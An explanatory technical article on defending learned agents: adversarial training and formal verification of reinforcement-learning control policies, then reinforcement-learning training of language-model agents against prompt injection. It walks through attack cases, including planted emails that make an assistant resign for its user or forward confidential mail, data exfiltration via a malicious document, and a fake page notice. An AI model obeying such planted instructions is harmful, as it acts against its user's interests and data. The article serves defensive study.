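# Adversarial training in reinforcement learning and formal verification of agent decisions as combined defences

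## Policies, attacks and proofs

Adversarial training and formal verification are two ways to defend agents trained by machine learning. Here, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and picks an action until its task ends. Adversarial training makes an agent more robust by training it on inputs, opponents or disturbances chosen to make it fail. Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a specified property for every case in a specified set.

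A wheeled robot can steer by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. A neural network turns the readings into scores for three actions (forward, left, right), and the robot takes the action with the highest score. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini use a robot of this kind as their example in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026). If there is an obstacle straight ahead, the robot should turn. An attacker who can tamper with the readings looks for a small change that raises the forward score above the other two, so that the robot drives into the obstacle. An attacker with a copy of the network can compute the gradient of the scores with respect to each reading, which gives the direction in which to shift that reading. Researchers first developed such attacks against image classifiers. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial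 Attacks and Training* (2024), Schott, Delas and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing in 2017 that the attacks also work on deep Q-networks, which learn to estimate how much reward each action will bring.

The other agent is an assistant built on a large language model. It reads its user's email and calls tools, such as one that sends messages. A single email can be enough to attack it. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an automated attacker plants an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the planted email, follows the instructions, and resigns on the user's behalf. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, the attacker tries to redirect an agent by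 hiding instructions in data it reads.

### The decision process

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding it. Its standard mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions the agent can take, a rule giving the probability of each next state, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent seldom sees the whole state, so most applications add observations, such as lidar readings, that give partial information about it.

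A policy is the learned rule by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The training loop is short. The agent observes, the policy picks an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that well-rewarded choices become more likely. What the algorithm tries to raise is the expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right]$$

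Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $R$ is the reward, $T$ is the number of steps, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all runs the policy might produce. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward of 10 at step 3 adds 7.29 to the return.

The email assistant loosely fits the same scheme. Its state includes the inbox and calendar, its observation is the text given to the model, and its actions are tool calls and replies. In both cases the return is an average over the situations that arose in training, so a policy can score very well and still fail badly in situations that almost never came up, which are the ones an attacker tries to create.

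### Where an attacker can act

The loop has several points of entry. The driving examples below come from Schott and colleagues.

| Point of entry | Control policy | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A false sensor reading hides an obstacle | A doctored figure in a document feeds into a payment |
| Actions | The car steers at a slightly different angle from the one the policy chose | Altered arguments reach a tool in place of the agent's own |
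| Environment dynamics | Nearby cars change speed during a lane change | A tool does something other than its description promises |
| Another player | An opponent leads a game into positions the policy handles badly | A second agent sends misleading messages |
| Text the agent reads | Seldom applies | An email, web page or tool description contains planted instructions |

A false observation doesn't change the state of the environment, so it does harm only if it changes the agent's decision. A change in the dynamics directly alters the next state, and therefore everything that follows, even when the policy chooses the same action as before. Another player is formally part of the environment, but can study the policy and adapt to it. Text is formally an observation, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel.

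All of these attacks, which are the subject here, take place at deployment, after training is over. In poisoning, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the training data or the model itself before anyone uses the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists poisoning separately from evasion, its term for attacks on the inputs of a finished model. Despite its name, "memory poisoning" counts as a deployment attack, because the attacker plants false notes in the store that a language-model agent keeps between sessions and does not touch the training data.

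Any claim that an agent resists attack needs a threat model, which states what an attacker can see, change and try, and how often. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort attackers by access in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*. An external attacker can only plant material that the agent may later retrieve, a user-level attacker can write into the agent's input, and an internal attacker can reach the model or its memory. External access can be enough to steal data. In the EchoLeak case they describe, a malicious document in a business email caused an agent to send a user's data to the attacker's server without the user doing anything.

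Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give a full threat model for *AutoPI*, their automated attack tool for language-model agents. The attacker places text where the agent will read it and knows both the user's task and the goal of the attack. It has no access to the model's weights or system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and is not told which defences are in place. It has a fixed number of attempts, and after each one it learns whether the attack worked and sees a transcript of the agent's visible behaviour. Damianakis and Psounis call this setting deliberately permissive, because a real attacker rarely knows so much about the target and risks detection with every failure. Unlike a test that uses a fixed list of old injections, this setting allows adaptive attacks, which are designed or trained against the finished defence.

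### Training as a min-max problem

Once the threat model has fixed a set of permitted disturbances, adversarial training becomes a contest over that set. Write $\Delta$ for the set, $\delta$ for one disturbance in it, and $L(\pi,\delta)$ for the expected loss of policy $\pi$ under that disturbance, where loss is simply the return with its sign reversed. The developer looks for the policy that solves

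$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\;L(\pi,\delta)$$

The formula works from the inside out. For any given policy, the attacker picks the permitted disturbance that causes the greatest loss. The learner then picks the policy for which this worst loss is smallest. Suppose policy A loses 1 point in normal conditions and 10 under the worst permitted disturbance, while policy B loses 2 and 4. Ordinary training selects A, while min-max training selects B, which loses one more point in normal conditions but six fewer in the worst case.

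*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) gave this form to the training of robust classifiers, drawing on a tradition in robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. It started with a precise definition of the attacks, which matters because the solution depends on $\Delta$. If $\Delta$ is too small, the policy meets disturbances in use that it never trained for. Schott and colleagues point out that $\Delta$ can also be too large, since a policy that must do equally well in every conceivable environment ends up choosing its actions at random.

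For the robot, an obvious choice of $\Delta$ is all readings within 5 centimetres of the true ones. There is no obvious choice for the email assistant, because a planted message can have any length and subject, and no measure of distance separates harmless emails from dangerous ones.

Adversarial training also only approximates a solution to the inner problem, which is to find the most damaging disturbance. It alternates between searching for a damaging disturbance and adjusting the policy, and the search can miss the worst one. Low loss against the training attacker may therefore mean either that the policy is strong or that the attacker was weak.

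### Counting successful attacks

The usual measure of adversarial training's effect is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack cases in which the attacker achieves its goal. ASR@k allows k attempts per case and counts the case as a successful attack if any attempt succeeds.

Tests define a successful attack differently. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. By that strict definition, 8,648 attempts (about 3 per cent) succeeded, with rates from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent depending on the model.

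The number of attempts matters at least as much. On a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5, a model by the developer Anthropic, 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance $p$ of success, the rate would follow

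$$\text{ASR@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

which for $p=0.047$ gives 38 per cent at ten attempts and 99 per cent at a hundred. The measured curve lies well below that. Probably some cases give way quickly while others hold out against almost anything this attacker tries, in which case the single-attempt figure is a poor guide to either kind.

Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time at one attempt and 2.0 per cent within fifteen, though on a different benchmark. The setting can affect the success rate more than a change of model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that in a graphical interface without added safeguards, attackers got through 17.8 per cent of the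 time at the first attempt and 78.6 per cent by the 200th.

Denominators also differ. For browser use, Anthropic gives its attacker 100 attempts per environment but computes ASR as a percentage of the attacks each model encountered, which gives 8.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 without safeguards. Gray Swan's figure, also for 100 attempts, is 63 per cent. The two results are compatible because the tests used different attacks and different denominators. Readers can conclude very little from an ASR without knowing its threat model, k and denominator.

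### Proof and testing

Every ASR comes from a sample of attacks. Formal verification makes a claim about all inputs in a set. Let $f$ be the robot's network, $X$ the set of all readings within the permitted error of one that shows an obstacle ahead, and $U$ the set of outputs in which "forward" has the top score. The claim is

$$\forall x\in X:\; f(x)\notin U$$

This is a specification, a formal-language statement of the property to be proved. A counterexample is a specific input or state on which the specification fails. In this case, it would be a set of lidar readings, within the permitted error, that makes the robot drive forward. One counterexample refutes the claim, even if the network behaves correctly on every other input.

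No amount of testing can prove such a claim when $X$ has infinitely many members. If 10,000 random readings cause no failures, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 random readings would cause one. That is useful if the readings vary because of random sensor noise, but an attacker chooses readings deliberately and needs only one that causes a failure.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it can always determine whether a system is safe. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Many practical verifiers are sound but not complete because they calculate outer limits for the network's scores instead of exact values. If the forward score can be at most 0.5 and the left score at least 0.6 anywhere in $X$, the robot never drives forward there, which completes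 the proof. If the limits are 0.7 and 0.6, the possible scores overlap. The robot may still be safe, because the two extremes may never occur together, but the verifier can't prove it. A complete verifier needs more computation, and Marzari and colleagues note that the time needed can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

Adversarial training and verification both bound the inner maximum, which is the worst-case loss over the allowed attacks. A successful attack gives a lower bound on this loss, and sound verification gives an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, the worst-case loss is known exactly.

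Both statements hold only for the chosen $X$ and property, neither of which is easy to write down for the email assistant. OpenAI concedes that the nature of prompt injection makes deterministic guarantees difficult. There is no accepted formal statement of "the agent does what its user meant". A narrower property, such as "the agent sends no email to an address outside the company", can be stated formally but would not have blocked the resignation letter.

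### What "reasoning logic" refers to

Verifying an agent's reasoning logic can mean verifying any of four things. The first is the network's computation, the arithmetic that turns input numbers into output numbers. The second is the reasoning text that a language model writes before it answers. The third is the plan, the list of steps the agent intends to carry out. The fourth is the agent's actions, such as the motor commands and tool calls it issues.

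A proof about one of these is not a proof about another. Suppose a checker confirms that every line of the assistant's written reasoning follows from the lines before. If one of the premises came from a planted email, the reasoning is still valid but leads to the conclusion the attacker wanted. The check also doesn't show whether the network's internal computation matched the written reasoning. Plans and actions can differ too, and in some systems different models produce them. Kim and colleagues distinguish planners, which break a task into steps, from actors, which carry out the steps. A plan to "look up the client's address, then send the invoice" may satisfy every rule, but the actor may still fill in an address that an attacker supplied.

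A runtime check, called a shield in reinforcement learning, examines each proposed action and blocks or replaces any that breaks a rule. For example, it could block a resignation letter even if no one could explain why the model wrote it, but only if someone had written a rule against resigning.

The robot writes no reasoning and may have no explicit plan, but there is still a gap between its computation and its actions. The proof about $f$ covers one decision on one set of readings. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still lead to a collision, because small errors add up over many steps.

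## Training a control policy against an adversary

Researchers first tried to make control policies robust with the adversarial training that had worked for image classifiers. This is harder for a policy because the attacker can change the input at every step, and each bad action affects the states the agent reaches next.

### Replaying perturbed observations

In 2017 Kos and Song, and separately Behzadan and Munir, attacked deep Q-networks while the networks were learning Atari video games, and trained them on the perturbed screens. Pattanaik and colleagues (2018) used a similar approach to train policies for simulated robots, with a stronger attack that takes several gradient steps. Their attack uses the critic, a second network that estimates how much reward an action will bring, and shifts the observation until the policy picks an action with a low estimate.

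Training against an adversary produced small gains in the game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that Behzadan and Munir raised the score under attack from −21 to −5. When Zhang's team repeated the training and tested it with a ten-step attack, the score under attack stayed at −21 and the score without an attack fell from 21 to 10.1.

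On simulated robots, the method could ruin the policy. Hopper, a one-legged robot, earns reward for hopping forward. Zhang and colleagues trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard training algorithm) and obtained a return of 3,168 without attack and 734 under the strongest of five attacks. When they attacked half of the training steps, these returns fell to 174 and 42. When they attacked every step, the returns fell to 6 and 4.

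The training attack may explain part of this collapse. PPO's critic rates states, not actions, so the attack looked for the false observation with the lowest estimated value, which is a poor measure of the harm done by the action it provokes. But the method also failed with DDPG, an algorithm whose critic rates actions. Attacking every training step cut Hopper's unattacked return from 3,302 to 973 and its attacked return from 606 to 24.

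### A second learner that applies forces

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, started from a different problem. Policies trained in a simulator often fail on a real robot because the simulator gets friction or mass slightly wrong. Such errors act like extra forces. More friction than expected, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A policy that can cope with any force up to a certain size should therefore cope with many modelling errors.

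In their method, known as RARL, a second policy learns which forces to apply. At each step both players see the true state $s_t$. The robot's policy $\mu$ chooses its action $a^1_t$, the adversary $\nu$ chooses a force $a^2_t$, and the robot receives a reward $r$ while the adversary receives $-r$. The robot's policy should solve

$$\max_{\mu}\;\min_{\nu}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a^1_t,a^2_t)\right]$$

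The algorithm holds the adversary fixed while it improves the robot's policy for several rounds, then holds the policy fixed while it improves the adversary, and repeats. If the adversary never changed, the policy could learn to counter only that adversary's particular pushes. In theory the game has an equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy, but computing it exactly takes too much computation, and alternating between the two is not guaranteed to reach it.

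The designer decides where the adversary can push. In Hopper, it could push on the foot, and in HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, on the torso and both feet. In a task where a cart balances a pole, the adversary learned to push in the direction the cart was already moving. Pushing the other way would have been less effective, because the policy could then have slowed the cart and steadied the pole.

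Training against this adversary did little or no harm to performance in normal conditions. The best RARL policy scored 5,444 on HalfCheetah, against 5,093 for the best ordinary policy, and 5,854 against 5,418 on the two-legged Walker2d. On Hopper and a swimming robot it scored about 1 per cent lower. To measure resistance, Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task, froze them, and trained new adversaries against them. The RARL policies withstood these adversaries better than the ordinary policies did, and also coped better with changed masses and frictions. However, the new adversaries were of the same kind as those in training, so the test is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker with other means. In Go, newly trained attackers have beaten programs already hardened against earlier ones.

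New methods still build on RARL. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026), for example, uses the same two-player game.

### Attacks on what the agent observes

Zhang and colleagues introduced the standard model of attacks on observations, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It extends the ordinary process with a set $B(s)$ of the observations the attacker may show the policy when the true state is $s$, such as all readings close to the true ones. The policy acts on the false observation $\hat s$, but the environment's next state depends on the true state $s$ and the chosen action.

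For a fixed policy $\pi$, the worst-case value of each state obeys the equation

$$\tilde V(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V(s')\right]$$

where $p$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$. For every permitted false observation, the formula works out what the policy would do and what would follow, and then takes the lowest result. Starting from any guess for $\tilde V$ and applying the formula repeatedly leads to the correct values. So the worst case of a given policy is well defined and, in a small enough problem, computable. Finding the best policy is harder, as an example with a single step shows.

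Suppose the world is in state A or state B with equal probability. Action a pays 1 in A and nothing in B, and action b pays 1 in B and nothing in A. The agent sees which state it is in, but an attacker may swap the observation. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the policy picks a when it sees A, and $p_B$ the probability that it picks a when it sees B. When the true state is A, the attacker shows whichever observation makes a less likely, so the agent earns $\min(p_A,p_B)$. When the true state is B, it earns $1-\max(p_A,p_B)$. Together these come to

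$$\min(p_A,p_B)+1-\max(p_A,p_B)=1-|p_A-p_B|$$

which is never more than 1.

| Policy | Average, no attack | Attacked, true state A | Attacked, true state B | Average, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the observation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always a | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Always b | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Choose at random, evenly | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

"Always a" earns the maximum of 1 in state A, and "always b" does the same in state B. No policy is optimal in both states, because the two payoffs can't add up to more than 1. Only choosing a and b with equal probability guarantees 1/2 in both.

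Now suppose the attacker is present in a share $d$ of episodes. The ordinary policy, which follows the observation, earns $1-d$ on average, while any policy that ignores the observation earns 1/2. Hardening therefore pays only when $d$ is greater than 1/2. Compromises don't help either. A policy with a gap $g=p_A-p_B$ between 0 and 1 earns

$$\frac12+\frac{g\,(1-2d)}{2}$$

so if attacks are rare the best gap is 1, and if they are common it is 0.

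Zhang and colleagues proved that in some state-adversarial processes no policy, random or not, is optimal in every state. An ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, always has such a policy. Their proof uses an example with three states and a discount factor of 0.99. The ordinary optimal policy has a value of 100 from every state without attack and 0 with it. Choosing at random has a value of 50 either way. Under attack, always taking the first action has a value of 100 from two of the states but 0 from the third. A designer who expects attacks may therefore have to decide which states matter more.

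Researchers disagree about how much this theorem matters in practice. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) restricts the attacker to false observations that don't change which action is best. Under that restriction, some policy is optimal both with and without an attack. Suppose a sensor in the two-state example reads 0 to 4 in state A and 5 to 9 in state B, and the attacker can alter the number only within the current state's range. The ordinary policy then earns 1 under attack. Li's team holds that most practical tasks meet this restriction. That seems plausible for most moments of a robot's run, but less so near a point where the best action changes. If a robot should turn at 50 centimetres from a wall and drive on at 54, an attacker who can shift the reading by 5 centimetres can make one distance read as the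 other.

### Penalising sensitivity to small changes

A policy that does nearly the same thing for every observation in $B(s)$ gives the attacker little to work with. Zhang and colleagues turned this into a bound. If $V$ is the ordinary value of a state, then

$$\max_{s}\left\{V(s)-\tilde V(s)\right\}\;\le\; C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

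The total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. The constant $C$ equals $2\left[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\right]$ times the largest reward, or 19,802 times the largest reward when $\gamma=0.99$. If rewards are never negative, a policy can then lose at most 100 times the largest reward in total. The bound is therefore informative only when the distance is below about 0.005, and it is mainly useful for identifying what to penalise.

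For PPO, where the policy outputs an average action $\mu(s)$ plus random noise with covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12\sum_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)$$

The training algorithm adds a multiple of this term to its usual loss. It can search for the inner maximum with noisy gradient steps, or compute an upper bound on it, as certified training does.

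With the gradient search, Hopper's return rose from 3,168 to 3,523 without attack and from 734 to 1,403 under the strongest of the five attacks. The largest gain came on Humanoid, a simulated human body with 376 state variables, where the return rose from 5,271 to 6,624 without attack and from 884 to 6,074 under attack. On some tasks, the defence lowered the score without attack. In the Atari game Freeway, the version with the upper limit scored 30 with or without attack, while the ordinary network scored 34 without attack and 0 with it.

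In the two-state example, this penalty would push $p_A$ and $p_B$ together and make the policy useless. It works on robots because similar readings usually require almost the same movement.

### Learning the attacker

Smoothing the network does not remove weaknesses in the policy itself. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, demonstrate this in a small grid world with a target and several traps. They computed the optimal policy exactly, as a table, so the weakness could not come from a neural network. Without an attack, the agent walked straight to the target. An attacker who could shift the agent's observed position by one cell made it step into a trap repeatedly. The policy failed because its route passed too close to the traps for an agent unsure of its position.

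The 2021 paper treats finding the worst attacker for a given policy as a separate reinforcement learning problem. If the policy stays fixed, it can be treated as part of the attacker's environment. The attacker's action is the false observation it shows the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's reward. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then train the attacker, which needs to run the policy but does not need its gradients. The learned attacker is far more damaging than earlier attacks. On HalfCheetah and the four-legged Ant, a strong earlier attack had left the agent with less than a tenth of its normal reward, while the learned attacker made the robots run backwards and earn large negative rewards.

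Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA) trains a policy against an attacker that alters the agent's observations. It seeks the policy with the highest expected return against the worst such attacker, and trains the policy and the attacker in turn, as RARL does. The agent's task is harder than in RARL because it has no way to check whether its observations are true. In RARL the agent observes the true state, so against a fixed adversary it faces an ordinary Markov decision process.

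Memory helps a policy withstand false readings, because an agent that remembers its last position and movement has reason to doubt a reading that puts it somewhere it could not have reached. In the grid world, a policy that used its history reached the target despite the attacker. For robots, Zhang and colleagues gave the policy an LSTM, a type of network that carries information from one step to the next, and found it more robust than a network without memory. Across four robot tasks, ATLA beat the smoothness penalty under strong attack in a few, and combining the two gave the best results.

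### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

Training an attacker takes many extra runs. Worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning (WocaR), which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, avoids them by estimating the policy's worst-case value directly and training the policy to raise it. It also penalises differences between the policy's actions on true and perturbed observations, much like the smoothness penalty.

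Li and colleagues compared several of these methods under the same conditions. They trained 17 agents per method on each of four robot tasks and reported results for the median agent. They tested with six attacks, two of which used learned attackers. Like ATLA, their max-min training aims to optimise return against the strongest observation attacker. Each cell below gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return under any of the six attacks.

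| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Max-min training | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| Smoothness penalty | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
| BARPO (explained below) | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

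WocaR greatly raised the return under attack on every task. Without an attack, it did better than ordinary PPO on Hopper but worse on the other three tasks, most of all on Ant, where its return was about a quarter lower than PPO's.

A better attack could still lower any of these returns under attack. On Walker2d, the policy trained with the smoothness penalty had a return of 2,775 against the strongest attack from the 2020 paper, but only 997 against a newer attack that learns which way to push the observation.

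### What resistance costs

Max-min training looks poor in this table. Compared with ordinary PPO, it gave up between 32 and 72 per cent of the unattacked return. Whether that is worthwhile depends, as in the two-state example, on how often attacks happen. If a method costs $c$ points of return in normal episodes and gains $g$ points in attacked ones, it pays when the share of attacked episodes exceeds

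$$d^{*}=\frac{c}{c+g}$$

On HalfCheetah, max-min training lowers the score without attacks by 3,636 points and raises the score under attack by 1,292, so attackers would have to be present in about 74 per cent of episodes for it to break even. On Ant, the break-even figure is 44 per cent. BARPO breaks even at about 6 per cent on both tasks, and on Hopper and Walker2d it beats ordinary PPO even when nobody attacks. The measured trade-off therefore results largely from the training method rather than the task.

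These shares are valid only if return captures everything that matters. A robot that falls down a staircase may do far more damage than its lost reward reflects, and hardening it would then be worthwhile at a much lower share. The figures are also noisy, with a standard deviation of 1,593 for BARPO's attacked return on HalfCheetah, half the return.

### Why too strong an attacker stops learning

Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the returns of different actions. If the adversary can make every run fail, all actions lead to the same return, and the comparison can't show which are better. A walking robot that the adversary knocks over in the first second never receives the rewards of walking well. Pinto and colleagues noted that very large forces made learning unstable, and that in the extreme case an adversary can always prevent success.

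Training may also produce a policy that is safe but useless. In the two-state example with constant attacks, the average return is $(1-|p_A-p_B|)/2$. A sensible policy with $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.2$ has an average return of only 0.15, and every small step that brings the two probabilities closer together increases it. Training ends with a policy that ignores its observation, and it stays there because any small step back towards using the observation lowers the return under attack.

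In that example, ignoring the observation is the best response. Li and colleagues show that training can also get stuck at such a policy when a better, equally robust one exists. The strongest attacker lowers the return of fragile policies much more than that of robust ones. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps, so if the path from a poor robust policy to a good one passes through fragile policies, every first step lowers the return under attack. In a simple test problem, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a low-value policy of this kind.

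According to *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, an attacker trained on the negative of the policy's reward may stop improving, and the policy then overfits to a weak opponent. The study therefore rewards the attacker for causing safety failures as well as for lowering the policy's return.

Other researchers have tried to keep the attacker's strength at a useful level. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) makes the attacker stronger as training goes on and reports better results than robust and ordinary baselines on two tasks. In BARPO, a method proposed by Li and colleagues, the attacker looks for the false observation that most changes the policy's choice of action, even if another would do more long-term harm. The policy trains on the return it earns under this attack, mixed with some ordinary training.

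Mixing in ordinary training doesn't by itself explain BARPO's results. Without it, BARPO still earned 75 to 156 per cent more than max-min training when not under attack, and 4 to 209 per cent more in the worst case. When Li's team mixed ordinary training into the max-min method, that method's unattacked return on HalfCheetah was 3 per cent higher than BARPO's, but BARPO's worst-case return was almost three times as high.

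### Attacks that preserve reward

All of these remedies set the attacker's strength without regard to where the agent is, but the same disturbance can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. An agent can lose nearly all its sensor information in an open field and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible, however long the agent trains. Attacks near the bridge can teach the agent to take a detour if there is one. Otherwise, they have to be weak enough there for some policy to get across.

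Their proposal limits the attack separately for each state and action. Let $Q^{\text{nom}}$ be the best return achievable from there without attack, $Q^{\text{worst}}$ the best achievable under the strongest attack, and $Q^{\xi}$ the best achievable under a particular attack $\xi$. The attack is allowed only if

$$Q^{\xi}\;\ge\;Q^{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,\big(Q^{\text{nom}}-Q^{\text{worst}}\big)$$

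If $\alpha=0.6$, the normal return is 100 and the worst-case return is 20, then a policy adapted to the attack must still be able to earn 68. Setting $\alpha$ to 1 rules out any harmful attack, and setting it to 0 allows the strongest attack.

The choice of $\alpha$ also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Roughly, it switches when the worst-case gain exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. At $\alpha=0.6$ that ratio is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions must improve the worst case by more than 15. Assuming attacks in 40 per cent of episodes would give the same ratio.

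No one can compute the best achievable returns for a realistic robot, so the algorithm estimates them. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy as a reference and trains a critic to predict that copy's return for any attack size. At each step it tries 40 attack sizes and finds the largest that meets the condition. It then draws the attack size from a random distribution that keeps 99 per cent of draws within that limit, and uses an ordinary gradient attack to choose the direction of the disturbance.

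Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah. They took a policy with 20 million steps of ordinary training, trained it for 30 million more under attack, and repeated each setting with three random seeds. Policies trained against one fixed attack size did well at that size but much worse at others. Policies trained against sizes drawn from a uniform distribution resisted a wider range of sizes. Reward-preserving training with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both at every attack size in the main comparison, and also had a higher return without attack. Under other kinds of attack, policies trained for a particular size sometimes did slightly better at that size than reward-preserving training.

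The evidence so far covers only one simulated robot and attacks on its observations. The tests used random noise and two gradient attacks. None involved training a new attacker against the finished policy, the kind of test that revealed weaknesses in earlier defences.

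## Training language-model agents against prompt injection

An attacker can shift a lidar reading by a millimetre in the direction the gradient gives, but can change text only by replacing one word with another. Gradients can still suggest which words to try. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) puts the fastest methods of this kind at about one GPU-minute per example, so attacking a training set of 19,000 examples once would take a single GPU about 13 days. The resulting attacks are also unreadable strings that simple filters catch. The methods below therefore use a second language model to write injections in ordinary prose, and judge them by how the agent responds.

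The agent also has to read the text that carries the attack. In Anthropic's example, a user asks for replies to meeting requests, and one of the emails the agent must read hides an instruction in white text to forward confidential messages. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the agent can refuse. An agent that stops whenever an email looks suspicious resists injection but doesn't do its job, much like the control policy that ignores its observations. Studies therefore report how often the agent completes the user's task, with and without an attack, as well as the ASR.

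### Rewarding the attacker and the agent

Most of these methods train both sides with reinforcement learning. Let $u=1$ if the agent completes the user's task and $v=1$ if it carries out the injected one, with 0 otherwise. In PIPETTE the basic rewards are

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=v,\qquad r_{\text{agent}}=u\,(1-v)$$

The agent receives a reward of 1 only if it finishes the user's task and leaves the injected task undone. It receives 0 if it refuses to do anything or obeys the attacker.

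To train the attacker, the algorithm samples a group of injections for the same task and compares each reward with the group's average $\mu$, in units of the standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If two of eight injections succeed, $\mu$ is 0.25 and $\sigma$ is 0.43. The successful injections get a value of 1.73 and the others −0.58, and training makes the successful ones more likely. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, they all get the same reward, so the attacker learns nothing from them. The walking robot has the same problem when its adversary always knocks it over.

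Methods differ in the order in which they update the attacker and the agent. He and colleagues first train the attacker against a fixed agent, then train the agent on the injections the attacker found. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) alternates between updating the two. ARLAS (*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, 2025) trains them together as a zero-sum game. According to Hashmi and colleagues, the ARLAS agent also plays against every earlier version of the attacker, which should keep it from forgetting old attacks. But Chen and colleagues put ARLAS's reported security gain at only about 1 per cent, even against weak, fixed injections on AgentDojo. This benchmark gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated workplace, banking, travel and messaging tools and plants injections in the data the agent reads.

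### Training in a simulated web

Hashmi's agent fills in web forms. Training it on new tasks and injections would normally require a website that could run each of them. Its training instead uses WebWorld-14B, a language model trained on real browsing data, to predict the page each action leads to. The attacker may ask for one planted notice per run, which WebWorld-14B writes into the next page. One such notice told the agent to click "Reset all", a button it was not allowed to use.

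A fixed set of tasks stops being useful once the agent can solve them all. The first stage of training therefore contains no attacks, only new tasks written by another model. That model's reward depends on the share $p$ of attempts in which the agent succeeds:

$$q(p)=1-2\left|p-\tfrac12\right|$$

A task that the agent solves half the time earns 1, and a task that it always or never solves earns 0.

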